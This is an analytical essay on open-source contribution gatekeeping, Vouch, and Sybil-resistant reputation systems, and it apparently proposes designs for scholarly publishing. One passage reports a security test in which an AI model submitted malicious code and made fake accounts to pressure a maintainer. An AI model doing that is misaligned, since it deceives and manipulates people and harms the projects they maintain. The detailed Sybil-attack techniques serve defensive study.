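Kuhle's model of readers and authors shows why this was a bad bargain. In the earlier example, where checking cost 0.4, readers stopped checking anyone with a reputation of at least 0.8. If a mistake did 500 times as much damage, that threshold would rise to 0.9996. A year of good contributions cannot show that somebody is that reliable, so it makes sense to keep checking everyone who contributes to software that many computers depend on.

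Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that the XZ backdoor and a more recent attack, the Shai-Hulud worm, both came from accounts that already had trust, so restricting outsiders would not have stopped them. Chiang thinks projects instead lack people to review changes and control over who may do what. This seems right, but the obvious rule, requiring a second maintainer to approve each change, would have sent Tan's work to Collin, who was already exhausted, and the attack worked largely because there was nobody else to do the work.

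The accounts that pressed Collin made it seem that a community was waiting, though they did not formally vouch for Tan. Collin could not tell whether one person was behind them all. An identity check on the mailing list would have made this harder, but it would have done little to stop Tan if the person behind the name could supply one convincing identity.

AI models may now be able to apply such pressure with little human effort. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project during a security test in July 2026 and made fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI warns in its *Incident Report* that the test, which had open internet access and some safeguards off, cannot show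 how likely such behavior is in other settings.

### More code than maintainers can read

Unlike the XZ attack, most bad pull requests come from people who have asked an AI model for a change and sent whatever came back. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who opened more than ten pull requests in a day at a data-processing project. The project responded by limiting open requests, much as arXiv capped monthly submissions. When Lamb commented on the code, replies often arrived within minutes and looked like unedited AI output.

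Some people contribute to open-source projects more to build a record of contributions than to improve the software. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, points out that recruiters look at GitHub profiles, which display a person's contributions. Anyone can now have a model pick some projects, find faults in them and propose fixes, without ever using the software. This is the equivalent of buying authorship of a paper, but it costs much less.

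*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests that maintainers labelled as AI slop rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the submitters had disclosed using AI. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label, and some gave reasons as vague as "looks AI to me", so the count surely includes some decent work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that large projects suffer most and that their maintainers' main worry is burnout.

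Rejecting everything that involves AI would be a mistake, though. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to a seven-year-old code library. Early AI fixes were often plainly wrong, but over the past year they have mostly been close to right. Maintainers therefore need some way to find the contributors worth their time.

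### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in early February 2026. In the announcement, Hashimoto argues that the effort of writing code used to keep out careless strangers, so projects could trust people by default, and that AI has removed this barrier. Vouch replaces that barrier with an explicit list of trusted people. Hashimoto credits the idea to a system already used by Pi, another open-source project.

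Vouch's list is a plain text file kept with the project's code. It names the users the project has vouched for and those it has denounced, who are in effect blocked. A maintainer adds a name by commenting on GitHub or typing a command. When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch can close it automatically if nobody has vouched for them.

Getting a vouch is supposed to be easy. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes the tool's guidance, which tells newcomers to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. Anyone who abuses the privilege risks being denounced. They could whitewash their record by opening a new account, but they would have to introduce themselves again to get that account vouched for.

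When Vouch was released, only people who could already change a project's code could vouch for others, so vouched users could not bring in more users. This prevented the chains of fake accounts that could grow at arXiv. A later release, announced by mitchellh, lets a project keep a second list of people who may vouch. That spreads the work, but adding names to the list freely would make such chains possible again.

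Maintainers who vouch for contributors to a software project also have a stronger reason to be careful than arXiv endorsers do. If someone they vouched for sends rubbish, they or a close colleague have to deal with it, whereas a bad author's arXiv submissions go to a moderator the endorser may never meet.

### Experience at Ghostty and elsewhere

Ghostty adopted the system and was still using it in September 2026, when Robles and German checked its rules. First-time contributors need a maintainer's vouch, after which they can open further pull requests without asking again. Robles and German found the rule while studying the AI policies of 209 projects. They compared it with the rules of four other projects whose maintainers use AI heavily and restrict outside code more severely. For example, OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts outside code only by invitation, and the web browser Ladybird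 accepts no public pull requests. The maintainers of all these projects still want outsiders to report problems.

There is little public evidence about how much Vouch has helped. ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, counted 3,024 stars for the tool on 16 February, 11 days after its creation. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they show interest rather than use. Robles and German describe the rule at Ghostty but don't compare the project's pull requests before and after the rule was introduced.

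Vanderose's figures can't settle the matter either. They peaked in May, three months after Vouch appeared, but GitHub had added its own controls in the meantime. Since February, maintainers have been able to turn off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators, and GitHub later added limits for outsiders, exempting trusted contributors. AI code was also improving. Pull requests that software closes automatically may never get a maintainer's label, so wider use of such tools would lower the count even if people sent just as much slop.

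A better test would be fairly easy, because closed pull requests normally stay visible on GitHub. Somebody could read a random sample of those that Vouch closed and count how many were sound. arXiv has no such record of the papers that its endorsement rule keeps out. It would also help to know how many of the people Ghostty vouched for later had code merged.

### Objections and Hashimoto's replies

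A manipulative person could charm a maintainer into vouching for them. According to It's FOSS, Hashimoto's answer to this objection is that a vouch only lets someone submit code, which a reviewer still has to merge. This is a good answer for newcomers, but it does not cover what happened at XZ Utils, where the danger came after Tan no longer needed a reviewer. Tan could easily have written a polite introduction, and Vouch is not meant to stop such a patient attacker.

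An AI model can write a polite introduction too. Hashimoto mainly wants to deter people who send a careless request and disappear, and waiting for a human reply may well put many of them off. But the wait hardly matters to somebody who runs software agents on hundreds of projects at once. Projects can demand more, since Vouch leaves the policy to them.

A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) gives some idea of what they might demand. Reviewers rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request deserved attention.

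| Sign | Reviewers who rated it highly or extremely influential |
|---|---|
| Professional response to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Response to failed automated checks or bot comments | 71.5% |
| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated intent to contribute more or become a maintainer | 21.3% |

An introduction under Vouch's model is closest to the last of these. Reviewers evidently care much more about what a newcomer does with the work at hand than about a profile or a promise. These are stated opinions, and busy reviewers may rely on familiar names more than they admit. But the people Neil complains about are trying to build profiles, so there is good reason to give a profile little weight.

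Most of the stronger signs appear only after somebody has opened a pull request and a reviewer has looked at it. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang suggests giving each newcomer one chance. If they waste it, they get no more attention until they show good faith in a way that takes more effort. This judges people on their work and needs no vouch, but it works only if a newcomer can't easily come back under another name. Vouch, by contrast, can turn away a good change that nobody has read.

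Robles and German raise a longer-term objection. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so maintainers who choose their contributors may keep choosing similar ones, and future maintainers will come from that group. Users who want a feature the maintainers don't care about can also no longer improve its chances by writing it themselves. Robles and German want projects to plan for finding new maintainers, but they don't recommend accepting pull requests from anyone again, because the reviewing work would return too.

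Hashimoto's general reply is that each project should decide whom to admit, and that he is "not the value police for the world". This is reasonable for the author of a tool, but the objection still applies to any project that admits only familiar people. The main difference from arXiv is that a programmer turned away by Ghostty can copy the code and publish a separate version, as the licence allows, while an author turned away by arXiv has no other server of comparable reach.

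XZ Utils shows the risk of having too few new maintainers. If Collin had had several competent helpers, Kumar and Ens would have had much less to complain about, and Tan would have been one candidate among several. A gate that saves maintainers time now could make them easier to pressure in five years, when the founders are tired and few people know the code.

### Sharing lists between projects

Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share their lists automatically, so that a vouch or a denunciation in one affects the others. A good contributor would then need to be vouched for only once. An organisation can already keep one list for several of its projects.

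rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes VouchBook, a program that collects Vouch lists from all over GitHub and gives each user a score. Vouches from projects with many stars count for more. Next, rosslazer plans to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically.

When projects share vouches, one project's mistake can let a bad applicant into all of them. Suppose that 30 projects each have a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a certain bad applicant, and that the applicant tries them all. If the projects keep separate lists, the applicant can expect to get into 0.6 of them. If they accept one another's vouches, there is a 45% chance that at least one will make the mistake and let the applicant into all 30, which raises the expected number to about 14. Requiring vouches from two different projects would cut the chance of getting into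 all 30 from 45% to 12%, while a sound newcomer would need only two introductions instead of the 30 needed with separate lists.

This assumes that the projects are honest and make their mistakes independently. An attacker could also create projects just to vouch for fake accounts. VouchBook weights vouches by stars, which would make a new project with no stars nearly useless to the attacker, but somebody with many accounts could add stars. Counting only vouches that lead back to a few projects chosen in advance would be safer, and computer scientists have proved limits on how much fake accounts can gain under some such rules.

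Shared denunciations carry a different risk, because a maintainer who falls out with a contributor could get that person blocked at projects where nobody knows about the quarrel. Hashimoto's announcement doesn't describe any way to appeal. Projects could sensibly treat an imported denunciation as a reason to look more closely at someone, and let their own maintainers decide whether to block them.

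### Faults in code and faults in papers

Mistaken trust does less harm in software than in scholarly publishing partly because bad code often causes failures that people notice, while invented data in a paper does not. Projects run automatic tests on each proposed change, and users notice when a program crashes or slows down. Even the XZ backdoor, which Tan had carefully hidden, began to cause errors on Red Hat's versions of Linux nine days after its release. As maintainer, Tan dealt with the reports, published a misleading fix and then removed the errors in a second version of the backdoor. Freund was lucky to discover the backdoor nineteen days later, but it still had effects that could be noticed.

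Faulty code is also easier to withdraw than a faulty paper. Debian returned to an older version of XZ Utils on the day it received Freund's warning. Journals are much slower. SAGE needed 14 months to investigate Peter Chen's false reviewers, and publishers had retracted only about a third of the papers that readers had reported for sharing images. A software update replaces the faulty code wherever people install it, but a retraction can't undo whatever other researchers have built on the paper.

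The repair was harder than this may suggest. Debian returned to version 5.4.5, which removed the known backdoor, but Tan had been publishing releases since 5.4.2, so Debian still had software from Tan's time as maintainer. Two days later, Debian also stopped work to rebuild the machines that prepare its software, in case the backdoor had spread to them. Anyone who has trusted a dishonest person for two years has to recheck everything that person touched, in software as in science. Programmers at least have a dated record of each change and the account that made it.

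Vouch can use an easy entry test because a maintainer usually learns within days whether a newcomer's work is any good, and can withdraw the vouch before the newcomer has done much. Somebody who vouches for a preprint may never learn whether it was any good. A preprint server that copied Vouch would therefore need a harder test at the start, such as asking vouchers to read the paper, or a later check, such as rereading a random sample of vouched papers after six months. The later check is probably better for newcomers, because it holds vouchers accountable for their judgement without asking more of newcomers.

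## Trust networks that limit fake accounts, and what has been proved about them

One bad vouch can let a whole group of fake accounts into projects that share Vouch lists and servers that rely on endorsers. Computer scientists and economists have studied this problem since the late 1990s, mostly for file-sharing networks, online markets and social networks. They have proved that some defences can't work, and that others limit the damage under assumptions that may not hold among scholars.

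### Vouching without an authority

Douceur considered a computer that receives messages from many accounts and must decide which belong to separate parties. If no authority checks identities, the computer can test each account itself or accept accounts that others vouch for.

A test to limit fake accounts has to be something one party can't do several times at once, such as solving a hard calculation within a few seconds. Even then, someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as ten accounts. The system must also test all accounts at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to pass under any number of names, one after another. Writing a paper was once a rough test of this kind. It fails both requirements because AI now lets one person write for many accounts, and authors submit whenever they like.

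Vouching doesn't solve the problem of fake accounts. Suppose a computer accepts any account that five accepted accounts vouch for. An attacker with five accepted accounts can then vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest possible machine can get many accounts if honest members run their tests at different times. For example, the attacker can divide 1,000 honest members into 200 groups of five, pass each group's test under a different name, and end up with 200 accounts.

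Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone takes the tests at the same time, and each newcomer needs more vouchers than there are attackers. No large open network meets these conditions. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate fake accounts completely, but in practice somebody has to check each applicant by hand or in person.

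Some systems depend on an authority without their designers realizing it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organization that assigns them. A planned change to the address system would have undermined this method of identification. arXiv took a similar risk when it automatically endorsed people who had a university email address, since universities did not guarantee that each person would have only one.

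### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Fake accounts also let people escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this harms everyone else. Players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a new name is free.

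If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When players can change names at will, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can still discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and veterans cheat newcomers with probability *q*. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point. If the cheat then takes a new name, the next round costs more. Nine times out of ten a newcomer meets a veteran and risks losing 2 points, and the cheat also gives up the chance to exploit newcomers. Allowing for the one-in-ten chance of having left the game by then, the expected cost is

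0.9 × (0.9 × 2*q* + 0.1 × *q*) = 1.71*q*.

This outweighs the 1-point gain only if *q* is at least 0.585, so veterans must cheat newcomers almost 60% of the time. The average player then earns 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 points a round instead of 1. A newcomer's expected score in the first round is slightly below zero.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Veterans must on average do better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Exploiting newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this gap, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Without mistakes, players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. But when mistakes happen, somebody in a large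 group slips in almost every round, so that threat would destroy cooperation.

The theorem explains why so many honest newcomers face barriers they have done nothing to deserve. eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but shipped at once to an established buyer, and arXiv's endorsement requirement works in much the same way. The model can't be used to decide how high a server's barriers should be, though, because it assumes that everyone sees cheating when it happens, whereas a bad paper can go unnoticed for years. The barriers also don't deter an author who never needs a new name.

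An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one unchangeable pseudonym, like the credentials that Shah and colleagues want for reviewers. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a letter bearing a chosen pseudonym inside, and the issuer checks who the applicant is and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the issuer certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. Since nobody can start over under a new pseudonym, players have no reason to distrust newcomers.

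### Rules that treat every account alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that fake accounts can defeat any rule that applies the same formula to everyone, such as a citation count or an h-index. As Traupman explains, the theorem covers every reputation score that would stay the same if the accounts swapped names.

The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose there are 1,000 honest accounts, and an attacker creates 1,000 fakes and links them to one another exactly as the honest ones are linked. One of the fakes then has the same position in the copy as the most respected person has in the original. Since the rule uses only the links, it must give both the same score. Labbé's invented scientist, Ike Antkare, overtook Einstein on Google Scholar with far less fakery than this.

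A rule can tell the original from the copy if it starts from a seed, an account that the operators already trust. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind are sybilproof. One example is maximum flow, which treats each statement of trust as a pipe of limited width and scores an account by how much water can flow to it from the seed. An attacker can lay any number of pipes between fake accounts, but all their water has to come through the pipes that honest accounts laid to the attacker, and adding fakes doesn't widen those pipes.

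This protects the ranking of accounts better than it controls which accounts get in. If the software scores accounts one at a time, each of 1,000 fakes can score as well as the attacker's best account, so all of them may pass the same threshold. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) shows that any rule that judges accounts separately can provide only limited security. If the honest member who got in with the fewest vouches had two, an attacker who controls those two vouchers can put a fake in that member's place, and the rule cannot tell the difference. The attacker can repeat this with any number of fakes. At arXiv, one endorsement is enough to admit a fake because it is enough for an honest newcomer.

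The results also depend on how the attacker's gain is defined. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found that an earlier impossibility proof no longer holds under a more rigorous definition. They also propose stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable attacks.

### How Advogato limited the number of fakes

Levien's answer was to judge all the accounts together, so that they compete for a limited supply of trust. He put this into practice at Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and members whom the software accepted could post articles. The software worked as follows:

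1. The operators choose a seed.
2. The software counts how many certifications separate each account from the seed, and gives accounts a capacity that shrinks with distance. According to Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
3. Each account can keep one unit of trust and pass the rest on to people it has certified. An account with capacity *c* can therefore pass on at most *c* − 1 units.
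4. The software looks for the maximum flow, which is the way of sending trust out from the seed that lets the most accounts keep a unit. It accepts the accounts that get one.

It ran the calculation once for each level, ignoring certifications below that level.

Suppose attackers deceive some honest members into certifying fake accounts. The number of fakes accepted is then at most

the sum of (*c* − 1) over all the deceived members.

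This is because trust starts among the honest accounts, including the deceived ones, and can reach fake accounts only through a certification from a deceived member, who can pass on at most *c* − 1 units. Every accepted fake uses up one unit. If attackers deceive three members of capacity 4, at most 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 fakes get in, however many the attackers create. Under arXiv's rule, by contrast, the descendants of one fake account can keep multiplying until somebody notices.

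The limit also applies to honest people. Since all trust comes from the seed, a single seed with capacity 800 can admit at most 800 accounts, including itself. A server with 100,000 authors would need a seed with a capacity of at least 100,000. If that seed certified 50 people, each would have to pass on trust for about 2,000 accounts on average, and deceiving one of them could let in nearly 2,000 fakes. Honest newcomers certified by a deceived member would also compete with the fakes for that member's limited trust.

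### What went wrong at Advogato

Ruderman found a gap in the security proof. The bound uses members' capacities after the attack, and attackers can raise them. In Ruderman's example, an attacker deceives one member of capacity 400 and 400 members of capacity 1. If capacity is a fair measure of how hard a member is to deceive, the attack has a total difficulty of 800, and one would expect it to admit at most 399 fake accounts. But the attacker can get the capacity-400 member to certify one fake account, which then certifies the other 400 members. This puts them much closer to the seed, which raises their capacities from 1 to 25 and the bound to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

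The number that got in would probably be smaller. The important member can still pass on only 399 units, so the rest would have to reach the minor members by other routes. But the proof no longer rules out a large attack. In comments on the blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader suggested that the proof holds if attackers can only get members to certify fakes. Ruderman replied that attackers could get round this by routing the attack through a fake account.

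An easier attack was to pose as somebody famous. A member signed up as "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 users had certified the account as a Master, so the software gave it that rank. One of these users was fairly sure that the account wasn't Stallman's but thought he deserved the credit anyway. The impostors who registered as reviewers at AI conferences also relied on other people's achievements, but they had to deceive only the organisers.

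Ruderman also describes other reasons members had to certify people. They felt pressure to rate friends too highly, and one feature used certifications to choose which members' diaries a reader saw. This encouraged people to certify good writers, though certifications were meant for trustworthy, competent developers. An endorsement system could have the same problem if it also served as a public measure of esteem.

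Despite all this, Levien reported very little spam or abuse on the site, which had more than 1,000 active accounts. This is encouraging, but a discussion site for programmers gave people much less reason to cheat than a scholarly reputation does.

### EigenTrust and SybilRank

Other designs score each account by following trust links at random. EigenTrust, designed for file-sharing networks, works much like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker starts at a seed and follows trust links, but at each step has a 15% chance of going back to a seed. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

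Ruderman proved a bound for PageRank that doesn't have Advogato's flaw. If no walk starts at a fake account, the fakes' total score is at most (1/*p* − 1) times the deceived accounts' score before the attack, where *p* is the chance of stopping at each step. This is because a walk can reach a fake only after visiting a deceived account. With *p* = 0.15 the factor is about 5.7, so if the deceived accounts held 1% of the total score, the fakes can get at most about 5.7%. An attacker can still concentrate this score on a few fakes by linking the others to them.

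*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, which uses friendships that both sides have to accept. SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among the seeds. At every step, each account splits all its trust equally among its friends and collects what they send. After a while SybilRank stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result.

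After very many steps, every account would have the same trust per friend, so the ranking could not distinguish between accounts. But if only a few attack edges join the honest accounts to the fakes, trust spreads across them slowly. SybilRank therefore stops after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.

In a small example, four honest accounts are all friends with one another, and so are four fakes. One honest account, the deceived one, has also befriended one fake. One of the other honest accounts is the seed, which starts with 260 units of trust, and SybilRank runs for three steps.

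| Account | Friends | Trust after three steps | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 48.1 | 16.0 |
| Two other honest accounts (each) | 3 | 57.8 | 19.3 |
| Deceived honest account | 4 | 65.6 | 16.4 |
| Fake with an honest friend | 4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Three other fakes (each) | 3 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The honest accounts all rank well above the fakes. If SybilRank had kept running, all eight accounts would have ended up with 10 units per friend.

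Cao and colleagues proved that if *g* attack edges fall at random in a network of *n* accounts, the number of fakes that SybilRank ranks above honest users grows no faster than *g* × log *n*, however many fakes the attacker creates. Doubling the attack edges doubles the bound, as does growing the network from 10,000 accounts to 100 million. The proof relies on SybilRank keeping the total amount of trust constant. Because SybilRank stops early, the fakes as a group hold less than their long-run share of trust and the honest accounts hold more. Honest accounts all have nearly the same trust per friend, and the fakes have only enough trust in total for a limited number of them to reach that level.

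The theorem also assumes that honest accounts are well connected, so that a random walk among them can soon reach almost any of them. SybilGuard, an earlier defence that needs no central operator, relies on the same two assumptions, as Prost notes.

In simulations with 5,000 fakes, EigenTrust made at least 20% more errors than SybilRank in most attacks. EigenTrust's random walk keeps returning to the seeds, so accounts near a seed score very high, while most honest accounts get scores that look just like the fakes'. Fakes also raised their EigenTrust scores by linking densely to one another. SybilRank cancels this advantage by dividing each account's score by its number of friends.

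### The test at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on a complete August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to inspect accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the inspected accounts were fake.

To choose seeds, the researchers used software to divide the network into 595 communities and inspected four people in each. They then ran SybilRank and checked samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher up, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Inspecting the bottom 200,000 would take about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes, while finding that many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

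These figures are impressive for a method that doesn't use data on what the accounts do, but they show only that most of the accounts SybilRank flagged were fake, not how many fakes it missed. The researchers had an estimate but could not publish it because of a confidentiality agreement. They acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high.

The team also left out very recent users, because a real person who has just joined has few friends and can look like a fake. This is similar to the newcomer problem that Friedman and Resnick described. A preprint server that used SybilRank would have the least information about new users, whom it most needs to judge, and would need another way to admit them.

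Tuenti used the ranking to decide which accounts its staff should inspect first, and did not suspend anyone automatically. A preprint server could use a ranking the same way, to decide which submissions its moderators check first. An honest author with a low rank would then get a closer reading instead of a refusal.

### Fakes with real friends

The main assumption behind SybilRank is that fake accounts get few links from honest users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren, using data the company supplied. According to Cao and colleagues, the study found that a sample of 660,000 fakes did not form close-knit groups, and that 70% of the fakes it detected had no links to other fakes. Any links those accounts had were therefore attack edges, meaning links to real users.

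Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account began with a link to whoever had invited it. The fakes there did form dense groups. The invitation rule makes Tuenti a closer parallel to arXiv, where a newcomer needs an endorser, but because of it the good results at Tuenti may not carry over to sites that anyone can join.

Tuenti later provided evidence that fakes make real friends, and *Íntegro* (2015), a paper on a rival to SybilRank, notes that simple social tricks can win them many. Íntegro's system first predicts which real users are likely to accept strangers as friends, then lets less trust flow through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it identified fakes at Tuenti with up to ten times SybilRank's precision. The method needs only predictions that are better than random guesses. arXiv could adapt it by giving less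 weight to endorsements from people who often endorse strangers, though some of those people are just generous to outsiders.

SybilEdge, a system built by Facebook researchers, evaluates a new account by whom it sends friend requests to and whether those people accept or refuse. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that SybilEdge would rank a random real user above a random fake more than 90% of the time, even when new users had sent only a few requests. arXiv has similar data when endorsers record their refusals, which is another good reason to ask them to do so.

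Another weakness is at the edge of the network. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks there defeat methods that look for groups of fakes with few links to honest accounts. Honest people at the edge also have few links to the rest of the network, so a group of fakes there doesn't stand out. In scholarship, the edge includes small specialities, isolated departments and researchers in countries with few international collaborators.

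### Links between scholars

No one seems to have published a count of how many links fake or corrupt researchers get from honest ones. Evidence on the three obvious kinds of link suggests that the assumption of few such links is doubtful for each kind, though for different reasons.

Endorsements are closest to what Advogato used, since one person deliberately vouches for another. But an arXiv author usually needs only one per field, so a network of 100,000 authors might have little more than 100,000 links, while accounts at Tuenti averaged about 250 friends each. As in a family tree, cutting a single link separates a whole branch. A professor who has endorsed 20 honest students looks the same as a cheat who has endorsed 20 fakes. SybilRank could do little to tell them apart, because the honest accounts aren't well connected either. Advogato's limits would still work, since they don't depend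 on dense links.

Co-authorship gives more links and normally takes months of shared work. Cao and colleagues ran simulations on eight networks, including two co-authorship networks. One covered 18,772 people in astrophysics, who had 21 co-authors on average, and the other covered 9,877 in theoretical high-energy physics, who had about five. But Cao and colleagues linked the simulated fake accounts to real people at random, so the tests don't measure how easily real cheats find honest co-authors.

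Paper mills make attack edges fairly easy to get. Their customers are mostly real people with supervisors and colleagues, so a customer can have ten honest co-authors from ordinary work and three papers bought from a mill. Each link to an honest co-author is an attack edge. In a test on a sample of Facebook with 10,000 real users and 5,000 fakes, 1,500 attack edges were enough to reduce SybilRank's chance of ranking a random real user above a random fake to 70%. If each of the 5,000 fakes had just one honest co-author, there would be 5,000 attack edges, more than three times as many.

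Co-authorship data would also need cleaning. One paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 pairs of co-authors, most of whom have never met, and one bad member of the collaboration would be linked to 999 people. A server could divide each paper's weight by the number of authors. It would also have to make every author confirm each paper, because otherwise paper mills could create links by adding famous names without permission.

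Authors can cite anyone without permission, so a trust score built on citations should account for which way each citation points. SybilRank treats every link as mutual, so a fake account could get 1,000 links by citing 1,000 respectable papers. A seed-based score that follows citations only from the citing author to the cited one would avoid this. But it would still count citations that honest authors give to bad papers they haven't read properly, and citations sold for $5 or $6 each.

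Choosing seeds is another difficulty, because any list of trusted scholars favours the people near them. Cao and colleagues found that SybilRank was more accurate with seeds spread across communities than with all of them in the central one, so a server should choose some from every field and region, though it would then have more seeds to check. SybilRank tolerates an occasional bad seed, since each holds only a small part of the trust, but it did worse when attackers befriended people close to the most popular seed. This is a risk with well-known professors, the obvious choice, because they receive the most requests from strangers.

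Researchers could test the main assumption with existing data, since Richardson and colleagues have a list of suspected mill papers and co-authorship records are public. For each person named on a suspected paper, they could count the co-authors who have no suspected papers of their own, and then check where SybilRank ranks that person. If these people rank as high as everyone else, trust links alone can't identify them, and a server would have to combine the links with other signals, as Prost proposes.

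## MagMell, a reputation design for scientific publishing that assumes attack

Trust links alone may miss paper mill customers who also have honest co-authors, so a reputation system needs other evidence too. In a paper on manipulation-resistant reputation, Prost, a computer scientist in Lyon, proposes MagMell, which combines several kinds of evidence. It is designed for a peer-to-peer network on which anyone could publish. Papers would be reviewed after publication, and an author's reputation would help determine how much attention their new papers received.

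Prost assumes that attackers know all the rules and combine several tricks. The design is meant to make cheating do attackers more harm than good, while still rewarding honest work. Nobody has built MagMell, and all the test results come from simulations with invented data.

### Getting an account that counts

Anyone could open a free account and read papers, but the account would carry no reputation at first. To activate its reputation, the holder would need a full member or an institution to vouch for them, or proof of being a distinct person. Newcomers with nobody to vouch for them could still publish. Unlike arXiv, MagMell would let them qualify through that work if trusted people in at least two research communities recognised it often enough over 26 weeks.

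A member who vouches for a newcomer would lock up some of their own reputation for a year and lose it if the newcomer were caught running fake accounts or colluding in that time. Each member could vouch for up to five people a year, and newcomers could not vouch for anyone in their first 26 weeks. Prost rejects an entry fee for the same reason as Friedman and Resnick.

These limits alone would not stop a chain of fake accounts. If every fake vouched for five more as soon as it could, the number of new fakes would grow fivefold every six months, about as fast as in the arXiv example. The stake should slow the chain, because each fake would first have to earn enough reputation to lock up, but Prost has not yet set the size of the stake. The one-year limit also helps patient attackers. Jia Tan released the XZ Utils backdoor 28 months after first contributing, by which time a voucher would have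 had the stake back.

### Five things a cheat would have to fake

MagMell would calculate ten measures from public records of publications, citations, reading and assessments. Prost groups them into five families by what an attacker would have to fake.

| What a cheat would have to fake | What MagMell would measure |
|---|---|
| Time | How long the author spends on papers before assessing them |
| Reputation at risk | Whether the author's assessments prove right, and whether they add information |
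| Support from separate communities | How much recognition the author's papers get, how much comes from other communities, and what share of the papers get any |
| Distinct people | How closely trust links connect the author, and the people who cite the author, to trusted seeds, and how often the author returns citations |
| A long record | Whether recent results match earlier ones |

Recognition means somebody cites or uses a paper. It would count for more from someone who is well trusted or works in another community. With the suggested settings, a citation from within a community of 1,000 people would count about a quarter as much as one from outside. In a community of 50 it would count 60% as much, so that small fields aren't penalized too heavily.

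This would make citation rings less useful. But bought citations may come from papers in unrelated fields, so it could reward them unless the citing authors' low trust exposed them.

Prost would choose five separate sets of seeds by lot, across communities and types of institution, and replace a fifth of each set every year. MagMell would use the median of the five results, so an attacker would need to capture three sets to control the median.

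Authors would be ranked only by recognition. The other nine measures would be screens that affect only authors who look abnormal. On each screen, an author in the lowest 2% would get a value below 1, proportional to their percentile, and everyone else would get 1. An author's score would be the lowest of their recognition percentile and their screen values. For example, an author at the 80th percentile for recognition would normally score 0.8, but if they were at the 1st percentile for citations from other communities, that screen would lower their score to 0.5.

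### Why the weakest signal sets the score

MagMell takes the minimum of its signals, so a cheat can't make up for a bad result on one by inflating another, as they could if it averaged them. Prost borrows this rule from the treatment of HIV, in which doctors combine drugs so that a virus resistant to one remains vulnerable to the others.

The model behind this uses the following quantities:

- s(*j*) is the value of signal *j* if the author doesn't cheat.
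- g(*i*) is how much the author uses gaming action *i*, such as getting citations from fake accounts.
- C(*i*,*j*) is how much one unit of action *i* changes signal *j*.
- c(*i*) is the cost of one unit of action *i*.
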